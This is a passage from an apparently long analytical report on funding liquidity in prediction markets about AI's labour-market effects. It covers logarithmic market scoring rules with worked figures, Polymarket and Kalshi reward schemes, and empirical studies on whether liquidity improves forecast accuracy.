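The most practical solution is probably to write contracts on events that would precede the distant outcome, such as a benchmark score, a rise in unemployment or a fall in the number of accountants. Markets could also pay forecasters before the outcome is known. Prices are a less reliable guide to probability when the outcome would change what a dollar buys. This barely affects a contract on there being fewer than 1.4 million accountants, since a dollar would buy about as much with 1.35 million accountants as with 1.45 million. It matters more for contracts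 on extreme outcomes. If labour force participation fell below 55% by 2030, the economy might have changed so much that the contract's price had never been a good guide to the probability.

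## Subsidised automated market makers

A sponsor who wants a forecast of software employment can get one without waiting for gamblers or hedgers by funding an automated market maker, which will trade with anyone at any time. The sponsor will probably lose money. The best-known design, which the economist Robin Hanson describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), starts from a proper scoring rule of the kind that can pay a single forecaster, and lets anyone replace the current forecast with a new one. Whoever replaces it receives what the new forecast earns and pays what the old one would have earned. However many people take part, the sponsor pays only the difference between what the last forecast earns and what the first would have earned.

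Traders see this as buying and selling contracts. Let q₁ be the number of contracts the program has sold on the event and q₂ the number it has sold on the opposite. The program tracks one quantity, the cost function:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much trading it takes to move the price. A trade costs the value of C after it minus the value of C before it. The price of the next small purchase is the rate at which C rises with q₁:

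price = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

Suppose a sponsor opens the developer contract with b = 1,000 and nothing yet sold, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 70% buys until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes

1,000 × ln(0.70/0.30) = 847 contracts.

The cost function rises from 1,000 × ln 2 = $693 to 1,000 × ln(e^0.847 + 1) = $1,204, so the trader pays $511, or about 60 cents a contract. If the event happens, the trader collects $847 and gains $336. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $511. At a 70% chance, the expected gain is

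0.70 × $336 − 0.30 × $511 = $82.

Buying more would mean paying over 70 cents for contracts the trader values at 70. A trader who cares only about expected profit and won't trade again therefore does best by moving the price exactly to their own belief. In the order book described earlier, the price stopped short of the trader's belief because the offers ran out.

### What the sponsor can lose

If the event happens, the sponsor owes $1 on each of the q₁ contracts and has collected C minus its starting value, b ln 2. The loss is therefore

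q₁ − (C − b ln 2) = b ln 2 − (C − q₁).

C is larger than q₁ because the sum inside the logarithm is e^(q₁/b) plus another positive number. The loss is therefore below b ln 2, or $693 when b is 1,000, however much people trade. The same argument applies to q₂ if the event doesn't happen.

The actual result depends only on the price when trading stops:

| Final price | Sponsor's result if the event happens | Sponsor's result if it doesn't |
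|---|---|---|
| 30¢ | Gains $511 | Loses $336 |
| 50¢ | $0 | $0 |
| 70¢ | Loses $336 | Gains $511 |
| 90¢ | Loses $588 | Gains $1,609 |
| 99¢ | Loses $683 | Gains $3,912 |

The sponsor loses money when traders have moved the price toward the outcome and makes money when they have moved it away. It therefore pays only for improvements on its opening forecast.

Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises its expected payment by opening the market at its own best estimate. If that estimate is 20%, b is 1,000 and traders eventually learn the answer, the expected loss is about $500, compared with $693 for a market opened at 50%. However, the worst-case loss is larger, because the sponsor could lose up to $1,609 if the event happens.

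The formula extends to any number of outcomes, with one term for each. If n outcomes start equally likely, the maximum loss is b ln n. A market on five ranges for the number of accountants could lose up to $1,609, while four separate threshold contracts that each opened at 50% could lose up to $2,773. The single market also keeps prices consistent without relying on traders.

Hanson's rule also helps with conditional questions. Under its logarithmic version, and no other, a bet on how many accountants there will be if AI reaches a benchmark does not change the probability that AI reaches it. Forecasting every combination of several questions costs the sponsor no more than forecasting them separately, though with many questions the prices can become very hard to compute.

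### How a subsidy pays for research

The trader's $82 has a general formula. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p gains b ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. Weighting these by the trader's belief, p, gives an expected gain of

b × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how much information separates them. For forecasts of 70% and 50%, it is 0.0823. Multiplying this by 1,000 gives the $82.

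Now suppose the trader has not yet done the research, and expects it to change their estimate from 50% to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. The expected gain is $82 in both cases, so a trader who is indifferent to risk would spend up to $82 on the research. If it costs $5,000, the sponsor needs

b = $5,000 / 0.0823 ≈ 60,800,

and its maximum loss is 60,800 × ln 2, or about $42,100. In this sense a subsidy buys research effort. It sets the most that a trader would pay to learn something, in proportion to how much the research is expected to move the forecast.

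The subsidy required depends heavily on how informative the research is:

| $5,000 of research moves the estimate from 50% to | b needed | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 998,000 | $692,000 |
| 70% or 30% | 60,800 | $42,100 |
| 90% or 10% | 13,600 | $9,400 |
| 100% or 0% | 7,200 | $5,000 |

A subsidy is therefore an efficient way to pay for research that nearly settles a question, but it is very expensive when the research shifts the odds only a little, as most research on how many accountants there will be in five years probably does.

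The sponsor's expected loss can be much smaller than its maximum loss. If 70% is the right forecast and trading stops there, the sponsor expects to lose the $5,000 that the researcher expects to gain. But if trading stays open until everyone knows the answer, the price will go to nearly zero or a dollar, and the sponsor will lose close to the full $42,100. The other $37,100 goes to whoever trades first on later news. Much of it could go to someone who reads the official statistics a few seconds before everyone else. A sponsor can avoid paying for that by ending trading before the figures come out, but it can't avoid paying for news that arrives without warning.

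Even the $5,000 assumes a trader willing to take a large risk. Moving the price to 70 cents with b at 60,800 means spending about $31,000, with a 30% chance of losing it all. If the contract takes two years to settle and pays no interest, the trader also gives up about $2,500 that the money could have earned at 4% a year. Some traders would buy less or skip the research. If two people do the same research, the first to trade takes the whole gain.

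The trader also has to be right, since Gu and colleagues note that a forecaster's expected profit in this kind of market equals the improvement in accuracy over the previous price. If the true chance is 60% and a trader moves the price from 50 to 70 cents with b at 1,000, the trader can expect to lose about $2, because overshooting by ten points is slightly worse than leaving the price ten points too low.

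### Can another formula do better?

Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, treat the automated market maker as a trader with a particular attitude to risk. It accepts any small trade that leaves its expected utility unchanged, and adjusts its prices as its holdings grow. They prove that its loss is limited if its utility function is undefined below some level of wealth. The loss is also limited if utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, because no possible gain could then make up for an unlimited loss. Hanson's formula is the special case in which utility is exponential.

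A subsidy also avoids the no-trade theorem, because informed traders can profit as a group when a sponsor is willing to lose money. Even a single trader can move the price, and traders don't need to be present at the same time.

Sponsors have limited scope to get more liquidity for the same money by changing the formula. Chen and Pennock prove that, among a broad class of formulas with the same maximum loss, none can be more liquid than another at every price. For example, Hanson's formula is more liquid near 50 cents than one based on logarithmic utility, but less liquid near zero and a dollar.

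They also find the least a sponsor must risk to guarantee a given minimum liquidity. With b at 1,000, Hanson's formula lets people buy about 40 contracts near 50 cents before the price moves by a cent, and more at other prices. To guarantee at least that much liquidity at every price, a sponsor must risk at least $500 with any market maker. With Hanson's formula the sponsor risks $693, so a different formula could save at most about 28%.

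### Choosing b in advance

A sponsor has to set b before it knows how many people will trade, how much money they will bring, or how much they know. *Optimizing the liquidity parameter of logarithmic market scoring rules prediction markets* treats this as a crucial design decision with significant effects on how the market performs. These are some of the consequences for a market that opens at 50 cents:

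| b | Maximum loss | Price after someone spends $100 | Expected gain from correctly moving the price to 70¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $69 | 82¢ | $8 |
| 1,000 | $693 | 55¢ | $82 |
| 10,000 | $6,931 | 50.5¢ | $823 |
| 60,800 | $42,100 | 50.1¢ | $5,000 |

If b is too small, one person betting $100 for fun can move the forecast 32 points away from 50%. Someone who knew that 50% was right would expect to make only about $26 by moving it back, which may not be worth the trouble.

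If b is too large, traders may not have enough money to correct the opening price. Suppose 50 people each have $100 to spend and all believe the chance is 70%. With b at 60,800, their combined $5,000 raises the price only to about 54 cents, so a reader would think opinion was almost evenly divided when everyone agreed on 70%. With b at 1,000, six of them could have moved the price to 70 cents.

A value of b high enough to pay for serious research can make the forecast worse if no serious researcher trades. Some later designs start with little liquidity and add more as trading grows, which helps when the number of traders is hard to predict. But they don't solve the problem of attracting the first researcher, because the reward is small at the start. For a contract on accountants, it would probably make more sense to find a few people who might do the research, ask what it would cost them,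 and calculate b from their answers.

### Why the large exchanges use order books

Polymarket used automated market makers until late 2022, when it moved to an order book, according to *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026). Users put equal numbers of a contract and its opposite into a pool, mostly hoping to profit from trading fees rather than to buy a forecast. Unlike Hanson's formula, Polymarket's set prices so that trades, apart from fees, kept the product of the two quantities constant.

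If someone puts $1,000 into such a pool at a price of 50 cents, their stake is worth $600 when the price reaches 90 cents and $199 at 99 cents, before fees. It loses value because, as the event becomes more likely, traders take out the contracts that will probably pay and leave the ones that probably won't. Paradigm's *pm-AMM* (2024) points out that people who leave their money in until the end are essentially guaranteed to lose all of it, apart from any fees. The program doesn't respond to news, so its price is out of date whenever something happens, and the fastest traders profit at the pool's expense. *SoK* (2025), a review of blockchain-based prediction markets, adds that these traders can empty a pool faster than its owners can withdraw their money.

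Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, examined 2,643 of Polymarket's automated markets and found that average losses from price changes exceeded average fees at every level of volume. The user who earned the most in fees collected about $131,000 but lost about $489,000. Only 26% of the people who supplied money made a profit, and those who did tended to leave before the markets settled.

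By contrast, 76% of the market makers Singh studied on Polymarket's order book made money, even without counting the rewards Polymarket pays them. This comparison probably makes the order book look better than it is, because Singh counted only people who had bought and sold repeatedly in at least five markets, and valued their remaining contracts at the last traded price, not at what the contracts eventually paid. Still, the difference is large, and there is a good reason to expect one. Feil and Nendel (2026) note in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that people who post offers in an order book can change or cancel them when news arrives. An automated market maker's price changes only when someone trades against it.

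Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi, give further reasons. An exchange with thousands of markets would need a separate subsidy for each, and couldn't adjust the formula once a market had opened. American derivatives rules are also written for exchanges that use order books. These are good reasons for a large exchange to switch, but they matter less to a sponsor that wants a few specific forecasts and has budgeted for a loss. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* concludes that an automated market maker is worth its cost until a market attracts enough traders. Most contracts on AI's economic effects still have few traders.

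Paradigm has proposed a formula for a sponsor in roughly this position, which reduces liquidity as settlement approaches to spread the expected losses evenly over time. The formula assumes that information arrives steadily, as in a basketball game, so it is poorly suited to a contract on an official statistic, where much of the information may arrive on one morning.

### A small trial on Polymarket

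A sponsor can still use an automated market maker on an exchange with an order book, by running a program that posts offers according to a formula. A grant-funded pilot tried this on Polymarket in 2023. It put $6,040 into six markets, including ones on the war in Ukraine, North Korean nuclear tests and the claimed discovery of a room-temperature superconductor. The organiser reported a loss of $4,391 and credited the program with $76,292 of trades.

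News caused most of the loss. In a market on whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea, the pilot lost $2,942 of the $2,960 it had put in. On the superconductor, the program bought 5,483 contracts at an average of about 22 cents, and they were worth 5 cents by the time of the report. The program kept buying while better-informed people sold. These two markets made up 88% of the total loss. (The total is approximate, since the accounts seem to treat contracts still held in three other markets as worthless, when they had a market value of about $335.)

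The organiser divided trading volume by the money lost and calculated that each dollar of liquidity had produced $17.37 of volume. Dividing by the money committed gives $12.63. The first figure is arguably the better measure of cost, since a sponsor gets back what it doesn't lose, but the sponsor must have the full amount available at the start.

Neither figure shows whether the forecasts improved. The pilot had no comparable markets without a subsidy, and trading volume is a poor measure of accuracy. A program that is slow to update its prices when news breaks can generate a lot of trading because those prices are wrong. Before-and-after screenshots did show smaller spreads and more depth, so the subsidy increased liquidity, at least for a while.

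The pilot also showed that a small sponsor has little influence over an exchange. The organiser had hoped for a market on AI regulation, but Polymarket came to prefer questions that would settle quickly and might go viral. It rejected some markets it had earlier agreed to, and two never appeared even though their contracts were already on the blockchain. The pilot's only AI market, on whether GPT-4 had more than 500 billion parameters, already existed. It received $305 and gained $11.

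The organiser concluded that automated market makers help keep a forecast available while news is breaking, but are a poor way to pay for research on a question that changes slowly. For a larger trial, the organiser suggested hiring a full-time trader to post large offers at regular intervals and stay out of the market when prices were moving quickly.

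## Sponsored rewards for traders who post orders

A sponsor can also pay market makers who already post offers in an order book to post more. The sponsor never owns a contract, so it doesn't gain or lose money on the outcome, and it knows the cost in advance. The market makers take the risk. They set their own prices and can withdraw their offers when news arrives, unlike the program in the 2023 pilot.

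### How Polymarket scores an order

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* sets out the formula the exchange uses to divide a daily pool of money among the people who post offers in a market. Each market has a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint, v. An order s cents from the midpoint scores

((v − s)/v)² × number of contracts.

(Polymarket can apply a further multiplier while a sports match is under way.) If v is 3 cents, an order at the midpoint counts in full, one a cent away counts for 44%, one 2 cents away for 11%, and one 3 cents away for nothing. Moving an order from 2 cents away to 1 cent away quadruples its score.

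Polymarket then adds up two scores for each trader. The first covers offers to buy the contract and offers to sell its opposite, which amount to the same bet. The second covers offers to sell the contract and offers to buy its opposite. The documentation works through an example with a midpoint of 50 cents and v at 3 cents:

| Side | Order | Distance | Weight | Contracts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
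| First | Buy at 49¢ | 1¢ | 0.444 | 100 | 44.4 |
| First | Buy at 48¢ | 2¢ | 0.111 | 200 | 22.2 |
| First | Sell the opposite at 51¢ | 1¢ | 0.444 | 100 | 44.4 |
| Second | Sell at 51.5¢ | 1.5¢ | 0.250 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Second | Buy the opposite at 48¢ | 2¢ | 0.111 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Second | Buy the opposite at 49.5¢ | 0.5¢ | 0.694 | 200 | 138.9 |

The first side scores 111.1 and the second 175.0. (The documentation labels two of the second side's orders in a way that would put them on the first side under its own equations. The table corrects the labels and keeps the distances, sizes and scores.)

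The score that counts is the lower of the two, or a third of the higher one if that is larger:

max(111.1, 175.0/3) = 111.1.

If this trader cancelled every order on the first side, the counted score would fall to 58.3. A trader who posts on only one side scores nothing when the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents.

Once a minute, at a random moment, Polymarket divides each trader's counted score by the total for all traders. If the other traders in this example have a total of 333.3 points, the trader's share for that minute is 25%. At the end of the day, Polymarket adds up each trader's shares over up to 1,440 minutes and splits the pool in proportion. A trader who holds a 25% share all day earns $7.50 from a $30 pool.

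### What the sponsor gets for the money

The six orders in the example tie up roughly $400 in cash and contracts, so $7.50 a day is a return of nearly 2% a day, before any trading losses. That would quickly attract other market makers, each reducing everyone's share, and they should keep arriving until the reward only just covers the risk and the use of the money. The same subsidy therefore supports much more depth on a quiet question than on a volatile one. If market makers want 0.1% a day, a pool of $30 a day can support about $30,000 of offers, but if they want 1% because the price often jumps, it can support only $3,000.

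The formula rewards larger offers near the midpoint, whether or not the midpoint is right. If the developer contract trades around 50 cents when the true chance is 80%, offers at 49 and 51 cents score the same as they would if the true chance were 50%. An offer to buy at 45 cents scores nothing in either case.

Market makers still have a reason to care about the true probability, because informed traders will profit at their expense if the price is wrong. The subsidy could pay for research through those profits. In the order book at the start of this report, a trader with a better forecast expected to make $29 on 500 contracts. If rewards brought ten times as many contracts at every price, the same trader could buy 5,000 and expect to make $290. Market makers would expect to lose the same amount, and a reward pool of $30 a day would cover such a loss about once every ten days.

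Rewarding traders for posting orders is a less direct way to pay for accurate forecasts than Hanson's automated market maker, which pays people for moving the price toward the outcome. The sponsor of order rewards pays the same amount whether or not anyone does any research.

### Who can add money

Polymarket used to decide which markets received rewards. According to van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, it opened sponsorship to all users in February 2026, saying that hedge funds, educational institutions and individuals could use it to make forecasts more reliable. A sponsor deposits a sum and sets a daily limit, so $1,000 at $100 a day lasts ten days. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* notes that the sponsor earns nothing in return. The money goes to market makers through the usual formula, on top of any rewards Polymarket itself pays.

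Several people can sponsor the same market, which might let organisations share the cost of a public forecast. In Struct's *Markets with Rewards*, a list from April 2026, a contract on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran had 15 sponsors but a reward of only $152. A contract on a tennis match had three sponsors and a reward of $2,404.

Kalshi's nearest equivalent pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day and runs until 1 January 2027. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* describes a similar calculation, with a snapshot of the order book every second. Each order's score is its size, multiplied by a discount factor once for every price step between the order and a reference price near the top of the book. With a discount factor of 0.5, an order two steps behind the reference price counts for a quarter of its size.

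Kalshi also sets a target size for each market, between 100 and 20,000 contracts. If the offers on either side add up to less than the target, the snapshot doesn't count and Kalshi reduces the payout. A trader with 20% of the score in a market with a $100 reward pool collects $16 if the offers met the target 80% of the time. Polymarket's formula has no such test, so a lone market maker could collect the whole pool with one minimum-size order on each side. A sponsor would get better value under Kalshi's rules, but they don't provide for outside sponsors.

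Kalshi also auctions some market-making roles through its *Liquidity Provider Program*, in which firms state the lowest payment they would accept for meeting set requirements in a group of markets. In June 2026 the groups included hourly weather in New York, oil prices and what President Trump would say, but none covered AI. A similar auction would help a sponsor of labour contracts learn what liquidity costs before setting a budget.

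An outside sponsor on Kalshi, or on Polymarket's regulated US exchange, might also need the exchange to file paperwork. In August, CFTC staff advised exchanges to consider whether they need a filing when intermediaries fund or deliver an incentive, according to *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026). A material change to an existing programme needs a new filing, which restarts a ten-business-day review, according to *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (Chmiel, 2026). The delay is modest for a contract lasting several years, but it makes small experiments with the reward more awkward.

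### The $70,000 mistake

The best-documented use of Polymarket's sponsor feature was apparently an accident. On 17 February 2026, a user added about $70,000 in rewards to a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that the money was to be paid over two days, at $35,634 a day.

Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compared the order book in the week before with the book from 18 to 20 February. The number of contracts on offer at the best price rose 23.5 times, mostly within minutes. Pushing the price up by a cent became 7.8 times as expensive, and pushing it down by a cent 12.7 times. The median spread was already at the minimum of about a tenth of a cent and stayed there. Other measures also changed a great deal:

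| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active market makers | 302 | 639 |
| Five largest market makers' share of volume | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| Snapshots in which someone could buy $100,000 of "yes" contracts | 4.3% | 100% |
| Large trades after which depth at the best price recovered within 30 seconds | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The first two rows compare 16 February with 18 February. The change was so large and sudden that the reward almost certainly caused it. But Telonex sells market data, and this is one unusual market. The sponsor offered more than a thousand times $30 a day, on a question where market makers had little reason to fear bad news. Some market makers also complained that they had not received the full reward, and Capozzalo and Squiffs suggest that Polymarket may have switched off part of it. Polymarket hadn't confirmed or denied this. It later let sponsors cancel their rewards.

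Telonex did not measure whether the forecast became more accurate, and this contract would be a poor test of that. It traded at around 3 or 4 cents, and most of that price probably reflected the cost of tying up money until the end of the year, which a deeper order book doesn't remove.

### A proposal for ten AI markets

In 2025 an active Polymarket trader proposed using the same rewards to improve forecasts of AI. Polymarket then had about 25 AI markets, and most offered very small rewards. A contract on whether AI would win a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad paid market makers a total of $5 a day, and its order book was thin. The trader wanted to raise $55,000, enough to fund rewards of $30 a day in each of ten markets for six months. Donors and forecasters would help choose the questions and write the rules.

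The trader mainly argued that the most profitable traders ignore illiquid markets. If a trader can buy only a few contracts, a slightly odd price isn't worth the time to check. With more depth, the same price might justify some research and a large trade. This is the difference between $29 and $290 in the earlier example. The reasoning seems right, but the proposal left open the empirical question of whether more depth leads to better forecasts.

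The trader also argued that AI questions would be cheap to support because their prices rarely change much from day to day. This is plausible for a question about the number of accountants in 2028, but less so for one about a benchmark score, which can jump when a company releases a model. The figure of $30 was a guess from experience, and the trader suggested starting at perhaps $100 a day for a few days to attract attention.

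The trader disclosed a financial interest, since higher rewards bring money to Polymarket traders, and offered to stay out of the sponsored markets or contribute personally. Outsiders had no formal way to fund rewards at the time, although a member of Polymarket's team had shown interest. It is unclear whether anyone put up the $55,000. Polymarket's sponsor feature gave outsiders a way to fund rewards the following February, but AI questions other than the monthly race still attracted little trading that summer.

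Polymarket has spent far more on other subjects. The spring 2026 version of its *Liquidity Rewards* lists more than $5 million for sport and esports in April alone, including $10,000 for each English Premier League match. The whole AI proposal would have cost about as much as the rewards for five and a half of those matches. In August, Polymarket set aside up to $550,000 for contracts on whether cryptocurrency prices would rise or fall over five minutes.

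### When market makers leave

A market maker stays in a market as long as income from spreads and rewards exceeds the expected losses to informed traders plus the cost of holding contracts. If spreads alone covered those costs, the market maker would probably have been posting orders before the rewards began. So the depth a sponsor pays for is likely to disappear when the payments stop, unless the market has by then attracted enough gamblers or hedgers to support it.

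*Gasp* (2026), a paper describing a cryptocurrency exchange, notes that money often moves quickly between trading pools in search of the highest reward. Cryptocurrency traders call this "mercenary capital". The paper proposes paying newcomers very little and raising the reward the longer they stay. This might work on a prediction market too, though the paper has no evidence from one. Telonex's data end around the time the $70,000 was due to run out, so they don't show how much of the new depth lasted.

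Exchanges can also keep market makers by giving them shares. Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Poised to Gain Stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that a large trading firm was to receive shares in both companies in return for providing liquidity. The shares would give the firm a lasting financial interest in each exchange, but not in any particular contract on accountants.

A sponsor of long contracts should probably expect to pay rewards until the contracts settle. At $30 a day, one five-year contract would cost about $54,750, almost exactly what the proposal budgeted for ten markets. A sponsor with limited money may do better to pay for depth when people need the forecast, such as in the weeks before a training agency sets its courses.

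### When news breaks

Market makers can also leave for a few minutes at a time. *Axient* (2026), a proposal for lending to prediction market traders, warns that the offers visible in a market may not still be there when a trader needs them, because market makers can withdraw ordinary offers whenever they expect to lose money.

Polymarket's formula does little to discourage market makers from withdrawing their orders when news arrives. A market maker who withdraws for ten minutes loses about 0.7% of the day's reward, or 5 cents out of $7.50. One who stays could lose far more. If news lifts a contract from 50 to 70 cents, someone with 200 contracts for sale at 50.5 cents loses $39.

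The cryptocurrency derivatives exchange dYdX, whose reward formula Polymarket largely copied, provides evidence on how long such gaps last. Chan (2023), in *dYdX*, examined the exchange's order books around three economic announcements. Depth near the midpoint returned to 75% of its usual level within two minutes for Bitcoin and ether, but took 7 to 15 minutes in two of the thinnest markets.

A 15-minute gap in orders hardly matters to someone who wants a forecast of employment in 2028. It may even save money, because unlike an automated market maker, market makers who cancel their orders in time lose nothing to the fastest traders. Gaps matter more to someone who needs a price during a crisis, or to a trader who has done weeks of research and finds that the offers vanish after the first purchase.

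*Axient* suggests that market makers post a bond, which they forfeit if they refuse to trade when called on. They would want higher payments in return, because the bond ties up money and they could no longer avoid losses by refusing to trade. A sponsor might instead promise to cover the losses of market makers who keep trading. This would be difficult on a US exchange, because the August guidance warns that covering losses or guaranteeing profits may encourage artificial trading.

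Paying for offers also attracts people who hope never to trade. On dYdX, Chan found a market maker who accounted for 15% of the Bitcoin volume from posted offers but received less than 5% of the rewards. Another, who kept offers in the book for more of the time, accounted for 10% of the volume and received 14% of the rewards. Polymarket's formula, unlike dYdX's, gives no weight to completed trades. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that some people collected rewards on offers and then cancelled the trades after someone had accepted the offers, although the researchers traced only about $13,400 in rewards to these accounts.

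### Sponsors who want to sell

Traders who already own contracts may be the most willing to pay for depth. Capozzalo and Squiffs describe a trader who thinks an event has a 75% chance and buys contracts at 50 cents in a neglected market. The trader needs buyers to take a profit before settlement, and rewards may attract them. If the price reached 75 cents, the trader would gain $2,500 on 10,000 contracts, which could easily justify spending $500 on rewards.

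This sponsorship can be useful to everyone, because the trader has found a bad price and the rewards encourage others to examine it. Rewards don't raise the price by themselves, so the trader makes the full profit only if others come to agree that the contract is worth 75 cents.

Sponsorship is more troubling when the sponsor knows the price is too high. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts priced at 50 cents and learns privately that they are worth 20 cents. Selling them in a thin market might bring an average of 40 cents, or $4,000. If the trader sponsors $300 in rewards and this attracts enough buyers at around 49 cents, the sale brings $4,900. After paying for the rewards, the trader is $600 better off, and the market makers have paid $4,900 for contracts worth $2,000. Van Haaster reports similar worries about sponsors who know more than the people they are paying.

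Market makers who have lost money this way will treat a sudden reward on an obscure contract as a warning, and will want more money to post offers. That would raise the cost for a sponsor who only wants a forecast. The sponsor could reduce this suspicion by giving its name, funding the market on a fixed schedule and promising not to trade in it, as the trader behind the AI proposal offered to do. An AI company's promise would also have to cover its employees, since they may know a benchmark score before anyone else.

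## Whether more liquidity makes forecasts more accurate

The accidental $70,000 reward made one Polymarket order book much deeper, but a sponsor who wants a good forecast should pay for depth only if it makes the price more accurate. In theory, depth could make the price more or less accurate. Traders can earn more from a correct forecast in a deep market, so they have more reason to do research. But markets often become deep by attracting people who trade for fun, and informed traders may not have enough money to correct all the pricing errors those people cause. Most studies that compare liquidity with accuracy have found little connection, though several could easily have missed one.

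### How a deep order book can slow the price

For *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) recorded the order books of TradeSports, an online exchange for betting on sport and financial markets, about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. The data contain 247,613 observations of 46,670 contracts, all on one-day questions such as whether the Yankees would win a game or the Dow Jones index would close at least 50 points higher. Traders' money was tied up for a day at most, so the cost of waiting hardly mattered.

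On TradeSports, contracts on unlikely events tended to cost slightly too much and contracts on likely events slightly too little. If liquidity improved calibration, this bias should have been smallest where spreads were smallest. Tetlock measured it as the average profit from buying contracts at 40 cents or more, minus the average profit from buying cheaper ones, in cents per dollar of payout:

| Spread | Bias in sport | Bias in financial markets |
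|---|---|---|
| 1¢ or less | 3.7¢ | 6.1¢ |
| 1¢ to 3¢ | 1.5¢ | 2.2¢ |
| 3¢ to 5¢ | 0.4¢ | 0.4¢ |
| More than 5¢ | 2.9¢ | 3.6¢ |

The contracts with the smallest spreads had the largest bias. These estimates are imprecise, and the financial contracts with the most depth had almost no bias, so the data don't show that liquidity worsens calibration, though they also provide no evidence that it improves it.

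Tetlock also tested how decisive the prices were. Among well-calibrated prices, those near zero or a dollar are more informative than those near 50 cents. Market makers withdraw when they expect news, which could make it look as if low liquidity produced informative prices. To avoid this problem, Tetlock used changes in liquidity that came from unrelated events. When sport was busy, the financial contracts became less liquid, and their prices moved further from 50 cents. In Tetlock's illustration, a contract at 75 cents with a 2-cent spread would have been at 83 cents with a 4-cent spread. Greater liquidity went with less decisive prices in all six tests, and the result was statistically significant in four. (The test assumes that liquid and illiquid contracts are equally well calibrated, which is only roughly true.)

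Tetlock's explanation is that some people leave offers in the order book without watching the news. Suppose a team scores and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. If 5,000 contracts are for sale between 51 and 59 cents, the price stays below 60 cents until traders have bought them all. If only 50 are for sale, the price reaches 60 cents almost immediately.

The trading records fit this account. During a game or trading day, people who accepted a standing offer just after a burst of trades made an average of 1.1% in sport and 1.4% in financial markets, at the expense of whoever posted it. When trading was slow, they made no clear profit. Before the event began, they generally lost money to the people who had posted the offers. Depth therefore steadied the price when there was little news but slowed its adjustment when there was a lot.

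A delay of a few minutes matters in a basketball game but not in a forecast of how many accountants there will be in 2028. Tetlock also left out observations with less than $100 traded, less than $100 on offer or a spread above 10 cents. The study therefore compares reasonably liquid markets with very liquid ones and can't show what happens when a sponsor pays for liquidity in a market that has almost none.

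### Kalshi's inflation markets

Kalshi's inflation contracts are closer to the labour contracts that Empiricrafting wants, because both settle on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by someone who joined Kalshi's in-house market-making team in 2022, analyses 149 inflation events between June 2021 and January 2026. Each event is a set of contracts on different thresholds for one inflation figure. The essay fits a bell curve to the prices and takes the curve's centre as the market's forecast. On average, the forecast differed from the published figure by about a tenth of a percentage point.

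Volume ranged from 7 contracts to more than 11 million. It was high in 2022, when inflation reached 9.1%, then collapsed, and recovered in 2025 after the brokerage Robinhood began offering Kalshi contracts. Over the whole period, volume explained only 0.8% of the variance in error size, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The essay concludes that volume barely matters once a market has a few expert traders.

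The 0.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Part of inflation is unpredictable, so even the best possible forecaster would make larger errors in some months than in others. Most of the variation in errors is therefore due to chance, so no feature of the market could explain much of it.

The essay's central estimate implies that errors are about 13% smaller when volume is ten times higher. Volume rose about 800-fold between the slump and April 2025, which would correspond to errors about a third smaller. But the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase runs from 33% smaller to 12% larger, so the data are consistent with both a useful effect and no effect. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 149 events as independent even though up to four of them concern the same month's inflation.

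The essay also misinterprets its calibration results, which show that the market's range of likely outcomes was too narrow, not slightly too wide. Traders were good at predicting the figure but too confident in their predictions. The essay reports that 86% of the 149 outcomes fell within two standard deviations of the market's forecast, but about 95% should have. The average error was 1.08 standard deviations, compared with about 0.80 for a well-calibrated bell curve, so the ranges should have been about a third wider.

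The average error fell from 0.131 percentage points in 2022 to 0.074 in 2025, which the essay attributes to practice. But inflation was also becoming easier to predict, as the essay acknowledges in its notes. Monthly figures had ranged from about −0.2% to 1.3%, and later stayed between 0.1% and 0.35%. The market's estimate of its uncertainty fell by about half or more, while its errors fell by 44%. These numbers therefore don't show that traders learned from practice, though they may have learned a great deal.

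The change in difficulty could also hide a benefit from trading volume. In 2022, high inflation attracted traders and made the figure hard to predict. By 2024, inflation was calmer and fewer people wanted to bet on it. Even if each extra trader had improved the forecast, errors could still have been larger in 2022 than in 2024.

### Hard questions attract more money

Polymarket, the exchange with the most money, looked the least accurate of three exchanges during the 2024 US election campaign. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, the price favoured the outcome that occurred in 67% of markets on Polymarket, 78% on Kalshi and 93% on PredictIt, which had the strictest limits and let nobody put more than $850 into a contract.

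How often prices favour the right outcome depends heavily on which questions an exchange lists. If 100 contracts cost 60 cents each and 60 pay out, the prices are perfectly calibrated but favoured the right outcome only 60% of the time. If they cost 95 cents each and 95 pay out, the figure is 95%. Polymarket listed many questions that were hard to call, such as the exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a particular word.

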